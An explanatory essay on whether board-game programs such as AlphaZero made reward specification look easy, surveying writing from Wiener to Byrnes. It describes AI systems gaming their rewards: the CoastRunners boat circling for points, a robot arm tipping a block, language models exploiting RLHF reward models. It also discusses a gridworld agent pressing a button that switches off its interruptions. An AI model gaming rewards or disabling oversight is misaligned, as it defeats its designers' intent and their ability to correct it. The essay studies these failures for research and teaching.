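# Did board games give a misleading picture of how hard it is to specify a reward?

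## What AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero were told to achieve

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, its surroundings change, and from time to time it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program to maximize the total reward it collects. The program's designers don't have to show it which actions are good, but they do have to decide what earns the reward.

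Between 2016 and 2019 DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory in London, published four programs that learned to play board games: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. All four played Go better than the best human players, and the last two also did so in chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Each program's reward was the result of the game, which a short piece of code can work out from the final position. Most tasks outside games have no result that is so easy to compute. The programs' success may therefore have made it look easier than it is to write a reward for, say, a household robot or a program that answers questions. Judging whether it did requires knowing what the programs learned and what their designers gave them.

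### Reward, policy, value and self-play

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, defines a game by its possible positions, the legal actions in each position, a rule that gives the next position after an action, and a reward function. For Go, the reward is zero at every step except the last, when the winner gets +1 and the loser gets -1. This is an outcome reward, meaning one that depends only on the final result. The referee, meaning whatever decides which actions are allowed and what the result is, is a game program here.

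A policy assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. A value is the expected outcome of a position if both players follow a given policy. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1 and draws are impossible, a value of 0.5 means that the player to move is expected to win three games in four.

The reward is the result of a finished game and comes from outside the learner, while the value is an estimate of that result made during the game, and it can be wrong. For decades, Go programmers had no trouble stating who had won, but they struggled to estimate value. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful heuristics for it, and programs had to learn the knowledge from game records or from their own play.

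Self-play is training in which a system plays against copies of itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM in the 1950s and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program in the 1990s. Self-play gives the learner an opponent of exactly its own strength and as many games as computing time allows. It also requires an independent way to judge the games, because two copies of a beginner cannot determine which of them played well.

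### Four programs, each with less help

AlphaGo's designers first trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, and it learned to predict the human player's move 57% of the time. They then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to win more often. A second network learned from self-play games to estimate the value of a position. In October 2015 the combined program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil, and in March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

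AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, did not train on human games. It started from random moves and learned only from self-play, using one network instead of two. It also did without hand-made input features and the fast random playouts that earlier Go programs used to judge a position, according to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that after three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

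AlphaZero followed in December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single algorithm for Go, chess and shogi, with a separate copy trained for each game. Chess and shogi allow draws, so AlphaZero estimates the expected outcome, whereas AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning. The peer-reviewed version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published a year later by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports a thousand games against Stockfish, a leading chess program whose designers had written and tuned its evaluation of positions by hand. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

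*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, November 2019) introduced MuZero, which did not use the games' rules in its planning. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and also learned 57 Atari video games.

| Program | First published | Learned from | Rules inside the planning | Reward at the end of a board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
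| AlphaGo | January 2016 | Human games, then self-play | Yes | +1 or -1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Self-play | Yes | +1 or -1 |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Self-play | Yes | +1, 0 or -1 |
| MuZero | November 2019 | Self-play | No, a learned model instead | +1, 0 or -1 |

Over four years, the designers removed one kind of help after another, but the only change to the reward, shown in the last column, was the addition of a zero for draws.

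### One game in AlphaZero's training

When AlphaZero plays chess against itself, its network receives the position and returns a probability for every move in a fixed list of 4,672, along with a value v between -1 and +1. Most of the listed moves are illegal in any given position. The game program identifies the illegal moves, and AlphaZero sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest until they again sum to one.

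AlphaZero then searches by running 800 simulations, each of which follows one imagined line of play from the present position. At each step, the simulation favors moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have not tried often. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, but if the game is over, the search uses the true result under the rules instead. The share of simulations that tried each move from the present position gives a second, usually better, set of move probabilities, and AlphaZero draws its move from them.

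The same procedure chooses Black's reply, then White's next move, and so on until the game ends. The game may end in checkmate or in a draw, either under the rules of chess or because it ran past a set number of moves. The game program then scores the final position as z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. AlphaZero labels every position in the game with that result, from the point of view of the player to move. If White won, positions with White to move are labelled +1 and those with Black to move are labelled -1.

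Each stored position now has three parts: the board, the search's move probabilities and the result. Training corrects the network so as to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = (z - v)² - p_search · log p_network + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the network's predicted value. The second, the cross-entropy, is small when the network's move probabilities agree with the search's. The dot means multiplying move by move and then adding up the results. The third term, regularisation, adds a small penalty, set by the constant c, on the size of the network's weights θ to discourage the network from memorising particular games.

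In an invented example, White has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and estimates the value of the position as 0.2. The search then runs 800 simulations, with 160, 560 and 80 going to the three moves. Its probabilities are each move's share of the simulations, which are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. White goes on to win, so the game's outcome, z, is +1.

- The value term is (1 - 0.2)² = 0.64.
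- The move term, with natural logarithms, is -(0.2 log 0.5 + 0.7 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.2) = 1.14.
- The loss before regularisation is 1.78.

Suppose a correction raises the value to 0.35 and shifts the move probabilities to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. The value term falls to 0.42, the move term to 0.93, and the sum to 1.35. The network now gives the position a higher value and gives the second move the highest probability, as the search did. If White had lost, the original value term would have been (-1 - 0.2)² = 1.44, and the correction would have lowered the value. The move term would have been the same.

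The result of the game enters the formula directly only through z. It also has an indirect effect, because the network's learned values steer later searches and some simulations reach finished games. Nothing in the formula rewards capturing a queen or keeping the king safe. If those habits help the network win, it learns them from the results.

The label records exactly who won, but it is a crude measure of any one position, since even White's blunders are labelled +1 in a game that White won. This worked for AlphaZero because misleading labels tend to cancel out over many games, and Silver and colleagues list 44 million chess games in nine hours of training.

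### What MuZero had to learn, and what it still received

The abstract of the MuZero paper says that the program mastered the three board games without any knowledge of their rules. The paper's appendix makes clear that this is true of the program's planning but not of the system as a whole.

According to the appendix, AlphaZero used the rules at three points in its search: to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves at each imagined position, and to recognise that a game had ended. MuZero replaces all three uses with a network that it trains. The network turns the real board into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and learns to compute the next hidden state from the current one and a move. The hidden states only have to support good predictions of moves and results, so they need not resemble a board.

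MuZero does not rule out illegal moves within its search, but the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. A simulation can also continue past checkmate, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value.

At the real position, however, Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero query the environment (the program that runs the game) for the legal moves and choose only among them. The environment also carries out the move, stops the game when it is over and returns -1, 0 or +1 for a loss, draw or win. They built some knowledge of the rules into the input format too. For chess, they gave the network the last 100 board positions, instead of the eight AlphaZero had used, so that it could predict draws correctly.

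In its general form, MuZero learns to predict move probabilities, the value and the immediate reward. For board games, the designers switched off the reward prediction, because no reward arrives before the end, and trained the value directly on the final outcome. MuZero had to learn how chess positions change, but the outcomes it trained on already counted checkmate as a win. In Atari, the network does learn to predict rewards, but from the points that the game awards. Predicting a reward that somebody else supplies is a much smaller task than deciding what the reward should be.

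Popular accounts have blurred what these programs were given. The Next Web's *Reinforcement learning* (2022) quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, as saying that the final version of AlphaGo "does not use any rules". This is fair if it refers to rules of thumb for good play, but wrong if it refers to the rules of Go. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) list what AlphaGo Zero received, including the legal moves in each position, a limit of 722 moves and a fixed scoring method.

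### Why this reward was unusually good

The game program determines the result without error. For a given final position and scoring rule, it returns the same result every time, however cleverly the player reached that position.

Scoring a finished game also takes almost no computation, and no person has to judge it. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, which produced about 1,360 results a second. The training was still expensive, because DeepMind needed 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games.

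The designers wanted a program that wins under the rules they chose, and a reward of +1 for winning matches that goal. AlphaGo won its first game against Fan Hui by two and a half points, and it would have received the same +1 for winning by fifty. A designer who cared about the margin would have needed a different reward. The designers also chose the move limits and the scoring method for Go, and one can argue over how well these match the game that people play.

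Reward specification means choosing or writing a reward so that maximising it gives what the designers want. For Go, the reward could be written in one line. For a self-driving car, Quanta Magazine suggests the task is more like carefully wording a wish to a genie: deliver the passenger promptly to the right place, obey every law, and weigh human life properly when the situation is dangerous and uncertain. A program can't check all of this from a final position, as it can the result of a Go game. A designer has to substitute something measurable, called a proxy reward, which can increase without the designers getting more of what they want.

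The Next Web gives the illustrative example of a driving system that receives -1 for hitting a wall and +1 for safely passing another car. Taken literally, this reward gives the car no points for reaching its destination, and the car could collect more points by circling a busy ring road all day. Scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, as this car would, is called specification gaming, or reward hacking.

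The first stage of AlphaGo's training, predicting human moves, is a milder example of a stand-in. Prediction accuracy is measurable and has a lot to do with playing well; Silver and colleagues found that small gains in accuracy brought large gains in strength. They still called winning the "correct goal" and then trained the network for it, and the retrained network beat the original in more than 80% of games. The AlphaGo Zero team later ran a cleaner comparison, training one network to predict expert moves and another of the same design by self-play. The first remained better at prediction, but within 24 hours the second was beating it at Go. The researchers could see this gap between prediction and strength because they could play the two programs against each other and count the wins; in tasks without such a count, researchers may have only the stand-in to look at.

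### Three questions in one

Whether board games gave a misleading picture of reward specification is really three questions, and the answers could come apart.

It is unclear how much harder it is to specify a reward for open-ended tasks, those with no agreed rule for scoring every possible outcome, than for games. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides based on a paper by David Silver and others, puts a Go program that maximises wins beside a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. A footnote reproduced in the slides says cleanliness might be measured by, for example, occasional human inspection. An inspector is slower than a scoring routine and may miss dirt inside the cupboards. But some valuable work outside games also has a strict test of success, such as a proof checker in mathematics, so the difference may be one of degree.

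Another question is whether board games misled anyone. Showing that a reward is harder to specify for kitchen tasks than for Go doesn't establish what researchers believed. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that games are "a very, very unusual thing", so he at least was not misled. For other researchers, the evidence has to come from what they said at the time and the rewards they later wrote.

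The last question is whether a misleading picture mattered. Researchers may have been overconfident without much harm, if a badly chosen reward is noticed early and easy to fix. Or they may have known that rewards are hard to write and used poor ones because they had nothing better, in which case the board games were not the cause.

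## The view that board games made rewards look easy to specify

Several researchers have remarked that board games come with a ready-made reward, unlike most other tasks. Some also say that the field has neglected reward design. A stronger claim would be that AlphaGo and its successors made researchers overconfident that rewards for other tasks would be easy to write.

### Daumé, Domingos and Irpan, 2016 to 2018

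In December 2016, nine months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the language-processing researcher Hal Daumé wrote in a blog post, *Whence your reward function?* (Daumé, 2016), that many reinforcement-learning researchers were "going all-in" on games as a path to broader AI. The objection he usually heard was that a robot in the real world can't practise for as long as a program in a simulated game. Daumé thought the reward was the bigger problem. Game makers want people to have fun, so they hand out frequent small rewards that point the player in the right direction. He doubted that the real world would offer rewards as frequent or as well defined.

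He and his colleagues had themselves invented a reward function for simultaneous interpretation, and it took them six months to notice a very simple way to game it. Their models never found the trick, which disappointed him. He wrote of specifying rewards for complex behavior, "I don't think we have any idea how to do this."

Daumé's examples are video games, and his argument only partly applies to Go. He says that a game would be much harder to learn if its only reward were +1 or -1 at the end, as it is in Go. Self-play makes up for some of this difficulty, because even a weak program wins about half its games against a copy of itself and so has some wins to learn from.

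Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine in February 2018 that games are unusual, and that skill in crafting the objective helps distinguish a great machine-learning researcher from an average one. His example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 with the objective of engaging people. By his account, racist insults engaged people best, and Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day. In the same article, Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, complained that most of the AI community had neglected a different problem, hidden information, such as an opponent's cards in poker.

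That month Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, published a post titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018). It listed the conditions that make reinforcement learning easier, including a "learnable, ungameable reward". Irpan wrote that two-player games have such a reward, but also that neural architecture search does. In neural architecture search, a program designs neural networks and is rewarded according to how accurate each network is on test examples.

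A reward needs both of Irpan's properties, but outside board games they tend to conflict. Rewarding only the final result is hard to game, but a learner that never reaches the result has nothing to learn from. Designers then add rewards for partial progress, and these can go wrong. Irpan describes a robot arm that Popov and colleagues trained in 2017 to pick up a red block and stack it on a blue one. To encourage lifting, they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. In one failure, the arm learned to tip the block over, which raised the bottom face without picking the block up. Rewarding only a finished stack would have prevented this, but Irpan notes that such a reward often makes the task too hard to learn.

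AlphaZero's designers never faced that choice, because self-play let the program learn from the exact reward. This is probably the best reason to think board games could mislead someone. A researcher who generalised from AlphaZero might conclude that it is enough to reward the outcome and let the program work out the rest.

Irpan also wrote that newcomers, drawn in by recent work, underestimate the difficulty of deep reinforcement learning "without fail". But he had many difficulties in mind, including the enormous amount of practice required and results that vary between runs. He thought newcomers underestimate the difficulty because it is much easier to write a story around a success than around a failure.

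### Russell on objectives that come with the task

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a textbook used at more than 1,300 universities, objects more broadly to what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He describes this model in *If We Succeed* (2022). It is the main one of the "fundamental assumptions" that he hoped his book *Human Compatible* (2019) would persuade AI specialists to rethink.

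Chess suits the standard model because its rules define what counts as winning. Recommending a medical treatment is different, in Russell's example, because patients, families, doctors, insurers and hospitals all have preferences that matter, and nobody knows them all at the start of a case. He counts the simulated Go board among the "artificially defined environments" that AI systems are now leaving. He sees very little chance that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly in the real world.

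Russell does say that the field neglected the problem. He writes that AI researchers in the 1980s accepted that a machine would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but kept assuming that it knew the objective perfectly. He calls uncertainty about objectives "surprisingly understudied".

On this account, however, the assumption was in place three decades before AlphaGo. Russell traces it to an idea of rational action as old as Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. Russell finds the same assumption in control theory, statistics and economics. Board games suit the standard model, but he doesn't say they produced it.

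### Karpathy's thought experiment

By 2024 AI companies were routinely training language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then trains to get higher scores from the reward model. In *RLHF is just barely RL* (August 2024), Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that this was a much weaker form of reinforcement learning than DeepMind had used for Go. He asked what would have happened if DeepMind had trained AlphaGo, its Go program, with RLHF.

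To train AlphaGo on human preferences, its designers would have shown people two Go positions at a time and asked which one they liked better. After collecting about 100,000 of these comparisons, they would have trained a reward model to agree with the human choices on average. AlphaGo would then have learned to play moves that led to positions the model scored highly. The results of games would not have counted in this training. Karpathy calls the score a "vibe check" and thinks the program would not have learned to play interesting Go.

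How much people like a position is only a proxy for winning, and it can mislead. When the AlphaGo Zero team compared two networks, the one that better predicted expert moves was the weaker player, which gives this some support.

Karpathy considers the other reason much worse. The reward model learns from a limited set of positions, and its scores for very different positions are partly accidental. Some bad positions will therefore get very high scores, and a program trained to raise its score will find them. The designers can add these positions to the reward model's training data, but further training will turn up others. Karpathy says the same thing happens to language models, which may start to repeat the word "the" over and over because the reward model scores this highly. Developers therefore have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

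Fixing either problem would not fix the other. A reward model that copied human judgment perfectly would also copy people's mistakes about Go. Even if the judges never made mistakes, a reward model trained to imitate them could still give absurd scores to positions unlike any they had judged.

The real AlphaGo also used a neural network to judge positions, but training didn't exploit that network's errors in the same way because the network learned from the results of finished games. In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, a position that the network overrated would tend to lead to losses, and later training used those losses to correct the network. In Karpathy's version, the program would never receive a result that contradicted the reward model.

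Nobody ran this experiment, and Karpathy's evidence for the more serious problem comes from language models, not Go. He also grants that RLHF is useful. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, for example, but they can pick the best of several, and RLHF uses that easier judgement.

Karpathy wrote that language models lacked an equivalent of winning the game. He asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. The Python rewrite is easier to reward than the joke, because tests can check much of what matters in a program and there is no comparable test for a joke. Karpathy thought the problem was difficult but "not in principle impossible".

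He did say that too few people appreciated his point, but the mistake he had in mind was treating RLHF as the same kind of training that produced AlphaGo. He did not accuse anyone of treating Go as a typical task.

### Complaints of neglect in 2024 and 2025

Kory Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, came closer to blaming games. In *The Reward Problem* (2024), he argues that researchers have put a great deal of effort into maximising a given reward and not nearly enough into where the reward comes from. He remarks that the AlphaGo paper covered its reward function in two brief sentences. He says researchers have been able to program their rewards because they work in environments that people also programmed, "but, we do not program the world".

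Mathewson also reports that some colleagues responded that it is better to study learning with simple rewards first. He replies that toy problems "are misleading" and delay work on the harder problem of satisfying human preferences. Other colleagues suggested that designing reward functions was "not our problem".

His own examples show that some game researchers thought hard about rewards and would have had little reason to believe they were easy to specify. When OpenAI trained a program to play the video game Dota 2, its designers rewarded a weighted mixture of signals chosen by people who knew the game well. They also tried basing the reward only on wins and losses, and that version learned about ten times more slowly. Sony's researchers, who trained a program to race cars in Gran Turismo, first rewarded progress around the track. The program could collect plenty of reward by following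 a fast opponent without risking a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking.

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, proposed making reward design a field of its own. He starts with AlphaZero's reward of +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, which is a tiny part of the code but determines what the program learns to do. He points out that if the designers swapped the two numbers, the program would become superhuman at losing Reversi instead of winning it.

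Byrnes says nobody knows what the right reward is for a general AI. His example is a seemingly sensible penalty for lying, which would really penalise getting caught, because the reward function can only respond to detected lies. Yet a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook will probably spend a few paragraphs on choosing the reward and the rest on maximising it. He gives some credit to researchers who have a proposal, including David Silver and Richard Sutton, though he considers their proposal flawed.

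Byrnes describes a similar imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers study how the brain learns from rewards far more than what the brain finds rewarding. This counts against board games as the explanation, since AlphaGo presumably did not cause the imbalance in neuroscience. A learning method may simply be a better research subject because it applies to many tasks, while a reward has to be worked out again for each one.

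The table sorts the seven authors by the strongest claim each of them makes.

| Author | Date | Strongest claim | Explanation offered for any neglect or underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daumé | December 2016 | Contrast | None |
| Domingos, in Quanta Magazine | February 2018 | Contrast | None |
| Irpan | February 2018 | Contrast; newcomers also underestimate the method in general | Successes make easier stories than failures |
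| Russell | 2019 and 2022 | Neglect | An old definition of rational action |
| Karpathy | August 2024 | Contrast | None |
| Mathewson | 2024 | Neglect | Researchers work in environments that people programmed |
| Byrnes | December 2025 | Neglect | None |

None of the seven says that success at board games made researchers overconfident about writing rewards. Irpan describes overconfidence, but about reinforcement learning as a whole. Mathewson calls toy problems misleading, but he is criticizing what researchers choose to work on, and his toy problems include much more than board games.

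### The argument in full

A supporter of the view can still build the stronger argument from these authors' points:

1. A reward produces what its designers want only if maximising the reward amounts to doing what they want.
2. In Go, chess and shogi, a reward for winning meets this condition, because the designers want the program to win and the rules settle who has won.
3. For open-ended tasks, designers have to use proxy rewards, which may not meet this condition.
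4. (Empirical) Researchers who saw programs master board games came to believe that rewards for open-ended tasks would be easier to write than they are.

If these premises are true, board games misled those researchers. The first three premises are mostly a matter of what the terms mean, and the works cited above illustrate them well. The premise about researchers' beliefs is historical, so it needs evidence of what particular people thought.

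### Did anyone overlook the difference?

The main objection is that drawing a contrast does not show that anyone had overlooked it. Daumé, Domingos and Irpan all saw the difference clearly while the board-game programs were still new. Irpan recalls being annoyed by an OpenAI post about a boat-racing program that collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. He thought it "blindingly obvious" that a badly specified reward would lead to strange behavior. Norbert Wiener had warned about badly chosen objectives decades earlier, and safety researchers at the AI laboratories were giving similar warnings by 2016.

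Researchers also have good reasons, unrelated to overconfidence, to work on games. Irpan points out that in Atari games everyone uses the same reward, so researchers can compare their learning methods fairly. A reinforcement-learning algorithm needs a reward, and a researcher who assumes one in a paper doesn't necessarily believe that writing one for a kitchen robot would be easy.

The best answer is that people can know about a difficulty and still give it too little weight. Irpan later conceded that the boat-racing post was good because speakers kept using its video to make audiences aware of the problem, which suggests that the problem was not obvious to everyone. If researchers had expected reward design to hold back most applications, more of them would probably have worked on it. Mathewson and Byrnes, writing years after AlphaZero, both say that too few did.

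This answer makes it plausible that researchers neglected reward design, but it doesn't show that they were overconfident about it. Researchers may avoid a problem because they think it is easy, but also because they think it is somebody else's job or see no promising way to start. The colleagues who told Mathewson that reward design was "not our problem" were saying it was somebody else's job. Mathewson also quotes the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which calls designing the reward "a critical part of any application of reinforcement learning". Students who read it may have had little practice at writing rewards, but the book did not tell them that the job was easy.

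Board games may not have caused the neglect, even if it is real. Russell dates the assumption behind it to long before AlphaGo, and one of Mathewson's examples of a hand-written reward is a pole-balancing task from 1983. At most, AlphaGo and its successors may have strengthened an existing habit by making it look successful.

None of these seven authors offers direct evidence of overconfidence. Such evidence might be a forecast from 2017 or 2018 that household robots would soon learn from rewards as simple as AlphaZero's, or a record of a team that wrote a careless reward and cited Go as its reason for expecting the reward to work.

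## The view that the difficulty was known from the start

On the opposing view, AlphaGo could not have misled anyone who worked on rewards, because they already knew how hard rewards are to specify. The written evidence for this goes back to 1960, and some of the earliest concerns machines that play board games.

### Wiener on checkers, war games and translation

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) uses IBM's checkers program as its main example of a machine that learns. The program scored possible moves by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and reviewed old games to find the weights that best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

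Wiener thought armies might use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train one on real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to use a war game, and the machine would learn to win under that game's rules. If the rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, he wrote, the machine would probably find a policy that "would win a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including national survival. The fault would then lie with the people who wrote the scoring rule, since the machine would have learned what it was trained to do.

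Wiener's other example is closer to the rewards that engineers write today. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, and unsaleable bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A fast machine may finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing. Wiener therefore wanted designers to make sure beforehand that they had given it the goal they wanted and not a "colorful imitation" of it.

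Four years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener explained why games are a special case. He defined a learning machine as one that adjusts its own workings to do better by some criterion of merit. In checkers and chess the criterion is winning, under rules that a child can learn in minutes. Players can always tell who has won, even when they are very unsure how to win. Wiener expected learning machines to spread to many activities with a "clear-cut, objective criterion of merit", and he named Go as one of the games that engineers had yet to take up. His example of an activity without such a criterion was the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, which no machine could learn to play well because the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules and so nothing counts as playing well.

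Wiener used translation as his example of a task that people have to judge. He thought a translating machine could learn only if it had either a complete set of rules for what makes a translation good or a person who could judge. He suggested a partial test, in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, a second machine translates it back, and someone who knows English checks that the meaning has survived. He called this test necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and it is not sufficient, since two machines that both left the text in English would pass. Wiener did not expect linguists to produce adequate rules in the foreseeable future. His best hope was an expert translator who would act as critic and teach the machine through exercises, much as a schoolteacher does. Half a century later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind also used a human critic instead of a written rule.

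Fifty-two years before AlphaGo, Wiener had described in print how a game differs from a task judged by people. Game-playing machines could not have misled him, because they were his reason for raising the problem. But the people who trained neural networks in 2016 may not have read him.

### What the textbook told students to reward

They are much more likely to have read the standard reinforcement-learning textbook, which Mathewson quotes. Since its first edition in 1998, the book has used chess to teach students what to reward. It recommends +1 for a win, -1 for a loss and nothing for capturing pieces or controlling the center of the board. A program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces and lose the game. The reward should communicate to the program "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved".

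A student who followed that advice would have written AlphaZero's reward, 19 years early. The advice is also a plain warning about proxy rewards.

One of the exercises describes a reward that sounds right but fails. A designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, and after a while notices that the robot is getting no better at escaping. The reader has to explain why. The likely answer is that the robot earns +1 however long it takes to escape, so escaping faster earns it nothing more. The usual remedy, mentioned elsewhere in the chapter, is a reward of -1 for every step before the escape.

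The textbook is weaker evidence about open-ended tasks. Its examples include collecting soda cans, escaping from mazes, balancing a pole and winning at checkers, and a sensor or a few lines of code can detect success in each. "Reward what you want" is good advice for a designer who can put her goal into a measurable form, but if the goal is a clean kitchen, she needs help doing that. The book's section on designing reward signals first appeared in the second edition, in 2018, so it isn't evidence of what students were learning before AlphaGo.

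### Warnings published alongside the Go results

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. In June, Dario Amodei and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One problem they described was side effects. If designers reward a robot only for moving a box across a room, the reward gives no weight to a vase standing in the way. Listing everything the robot should leave alone would be impractical, so they suggested a general penalty for changing the surroundings, measured against what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. They also suggested that a robot should treat its stated reward as evidence of what the designers want, which is close to Russell's later proposal.

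These were ideas for research, and the penalty had an obvious weakness. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that doing nothing is a poor standard of comparison when it would turn out badly.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, which Amodei and Jack Clark published at OpenAI in December 2016, describes the boat that Irpan found so unsurprising. The boat is from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race around a course but score points by hitting targets along it. OpenAI trained a program to maximize the score, and it found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

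DeepMind (2020) later analyzed the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards can change which behavior is best unless they are "potential-based", a condition that comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues. To meet it, the designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course. For going from s to a new situation s′, the learner then receives

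extra reward = γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much a reward loses in value with each step of delay. If γ is 1, the extra rewards around any closed loop cancel. A boat that moves from marker 3 to marker 5 and back again gets +2 and then -2. The CoastRunners targets paid out on every hit and never took anything back, so each lap of the lagoon was pure gain.

Researchers had therefore understood this kind of failure for 17 years. But Ng's condition helps a designer who knows the real goal and is adding hints toward it. It would not have helped OpenAI's team, who thought the score was a fair measure of the goal. Clark and Amodei write that they had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, so they had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

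The CoastRunners case counts against the view that nobody needed the lesson. Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems* only six months before, and his team still accepted a bad reward without checking it. They used the reward that came with the game instead of writing one, and that is safe in Go but was not in CoastRunners. Clark and Amodei don't mention Go, though, and the habit of trusting a game's score could just as well have come from Atari research, where everyone uses the game's score.

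They suggested several remedies, including imitation of human players and human feedback on the program's behavior. Human feedback became a working method in June 2017, four months before AlphaGo Zero, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. In this method, a person repeatedly picks the better of two short stretches of the program's behavior while it trains. This is the same RLHF that Karpathy later called a vibe check, but applied to a program's behavior instead of written answers.

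A program may need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game, so no one can judge everything it does. A person judges a sample and the reward model scores the rest, and those scores may be erratic in the way that worried Karpathy.

### A hidden score in a small world

The gridworlds paper appeared in November 2017, between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Leike and colleagues, all at DeepMind, built a set of environments no larger than 10 by 10 cells. In each, the program receives a visible reward, R, while the experimenters keep a second function, R*, that measures what they want. They call a task a specification problem if R and R* differ, and a robustness problem if the two are the same and the difficulty lies elsewhere.

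In one of these worlds, a program has to cross a warehouse to a goal. It gets +50 for arriving and -1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the program in place until the episode ends. A longer route passes a button that switches the interruptions off. Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the longer one 12 (these two numbers are invented).

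- On the direct route, the program gets 50 - 8 = 42 half the time and -100 the other half, for an average of -29.
- By way of the button, it always gets 50 - 12 = 38.

The visible reward strongly favors pressing the button. The designers want a program that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so R* counts only uninterrupted episodes. The direct route scores 42 on R*, and the button route scores 38.

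Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both became good at collecting the visible reward, but in the specification problems both scored badly on the hidden measure, R*. The researchers had expected this, because neither program could find out what R* was. The experiment demonstrates a problem its designers already understood, and it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. They could write R* down only because the worlds were so small. In a real task, they note, neither the program nor its designer has access to such a function.

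### Move 37 and the circling boat

In November 2018, eleven months after AlphaZero, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind explicitly contrasted games with other tasks in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The paper begins by explaining that games are useful for research because Atari games have a score and board games have a winner, so anyone can see whether a new method is an improvement. Most tasks people want machines to do, from answering emails to running a business, "do not come readily equipped with a reward function", they write, and the objective exists only in the user's intentions.

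Their best example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. No human would have recommended it, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. Designers would like creative solutions of this kind in other tasks, but not solutions like the circling boat's, though both are surprising ways to get a high score. In Go, designers don't have to tell them apart, because any legal route to a win is a real win. When the reward is a proxy, designers can't tell from the score alone whether a surprising solution is a discovery or an exploit.

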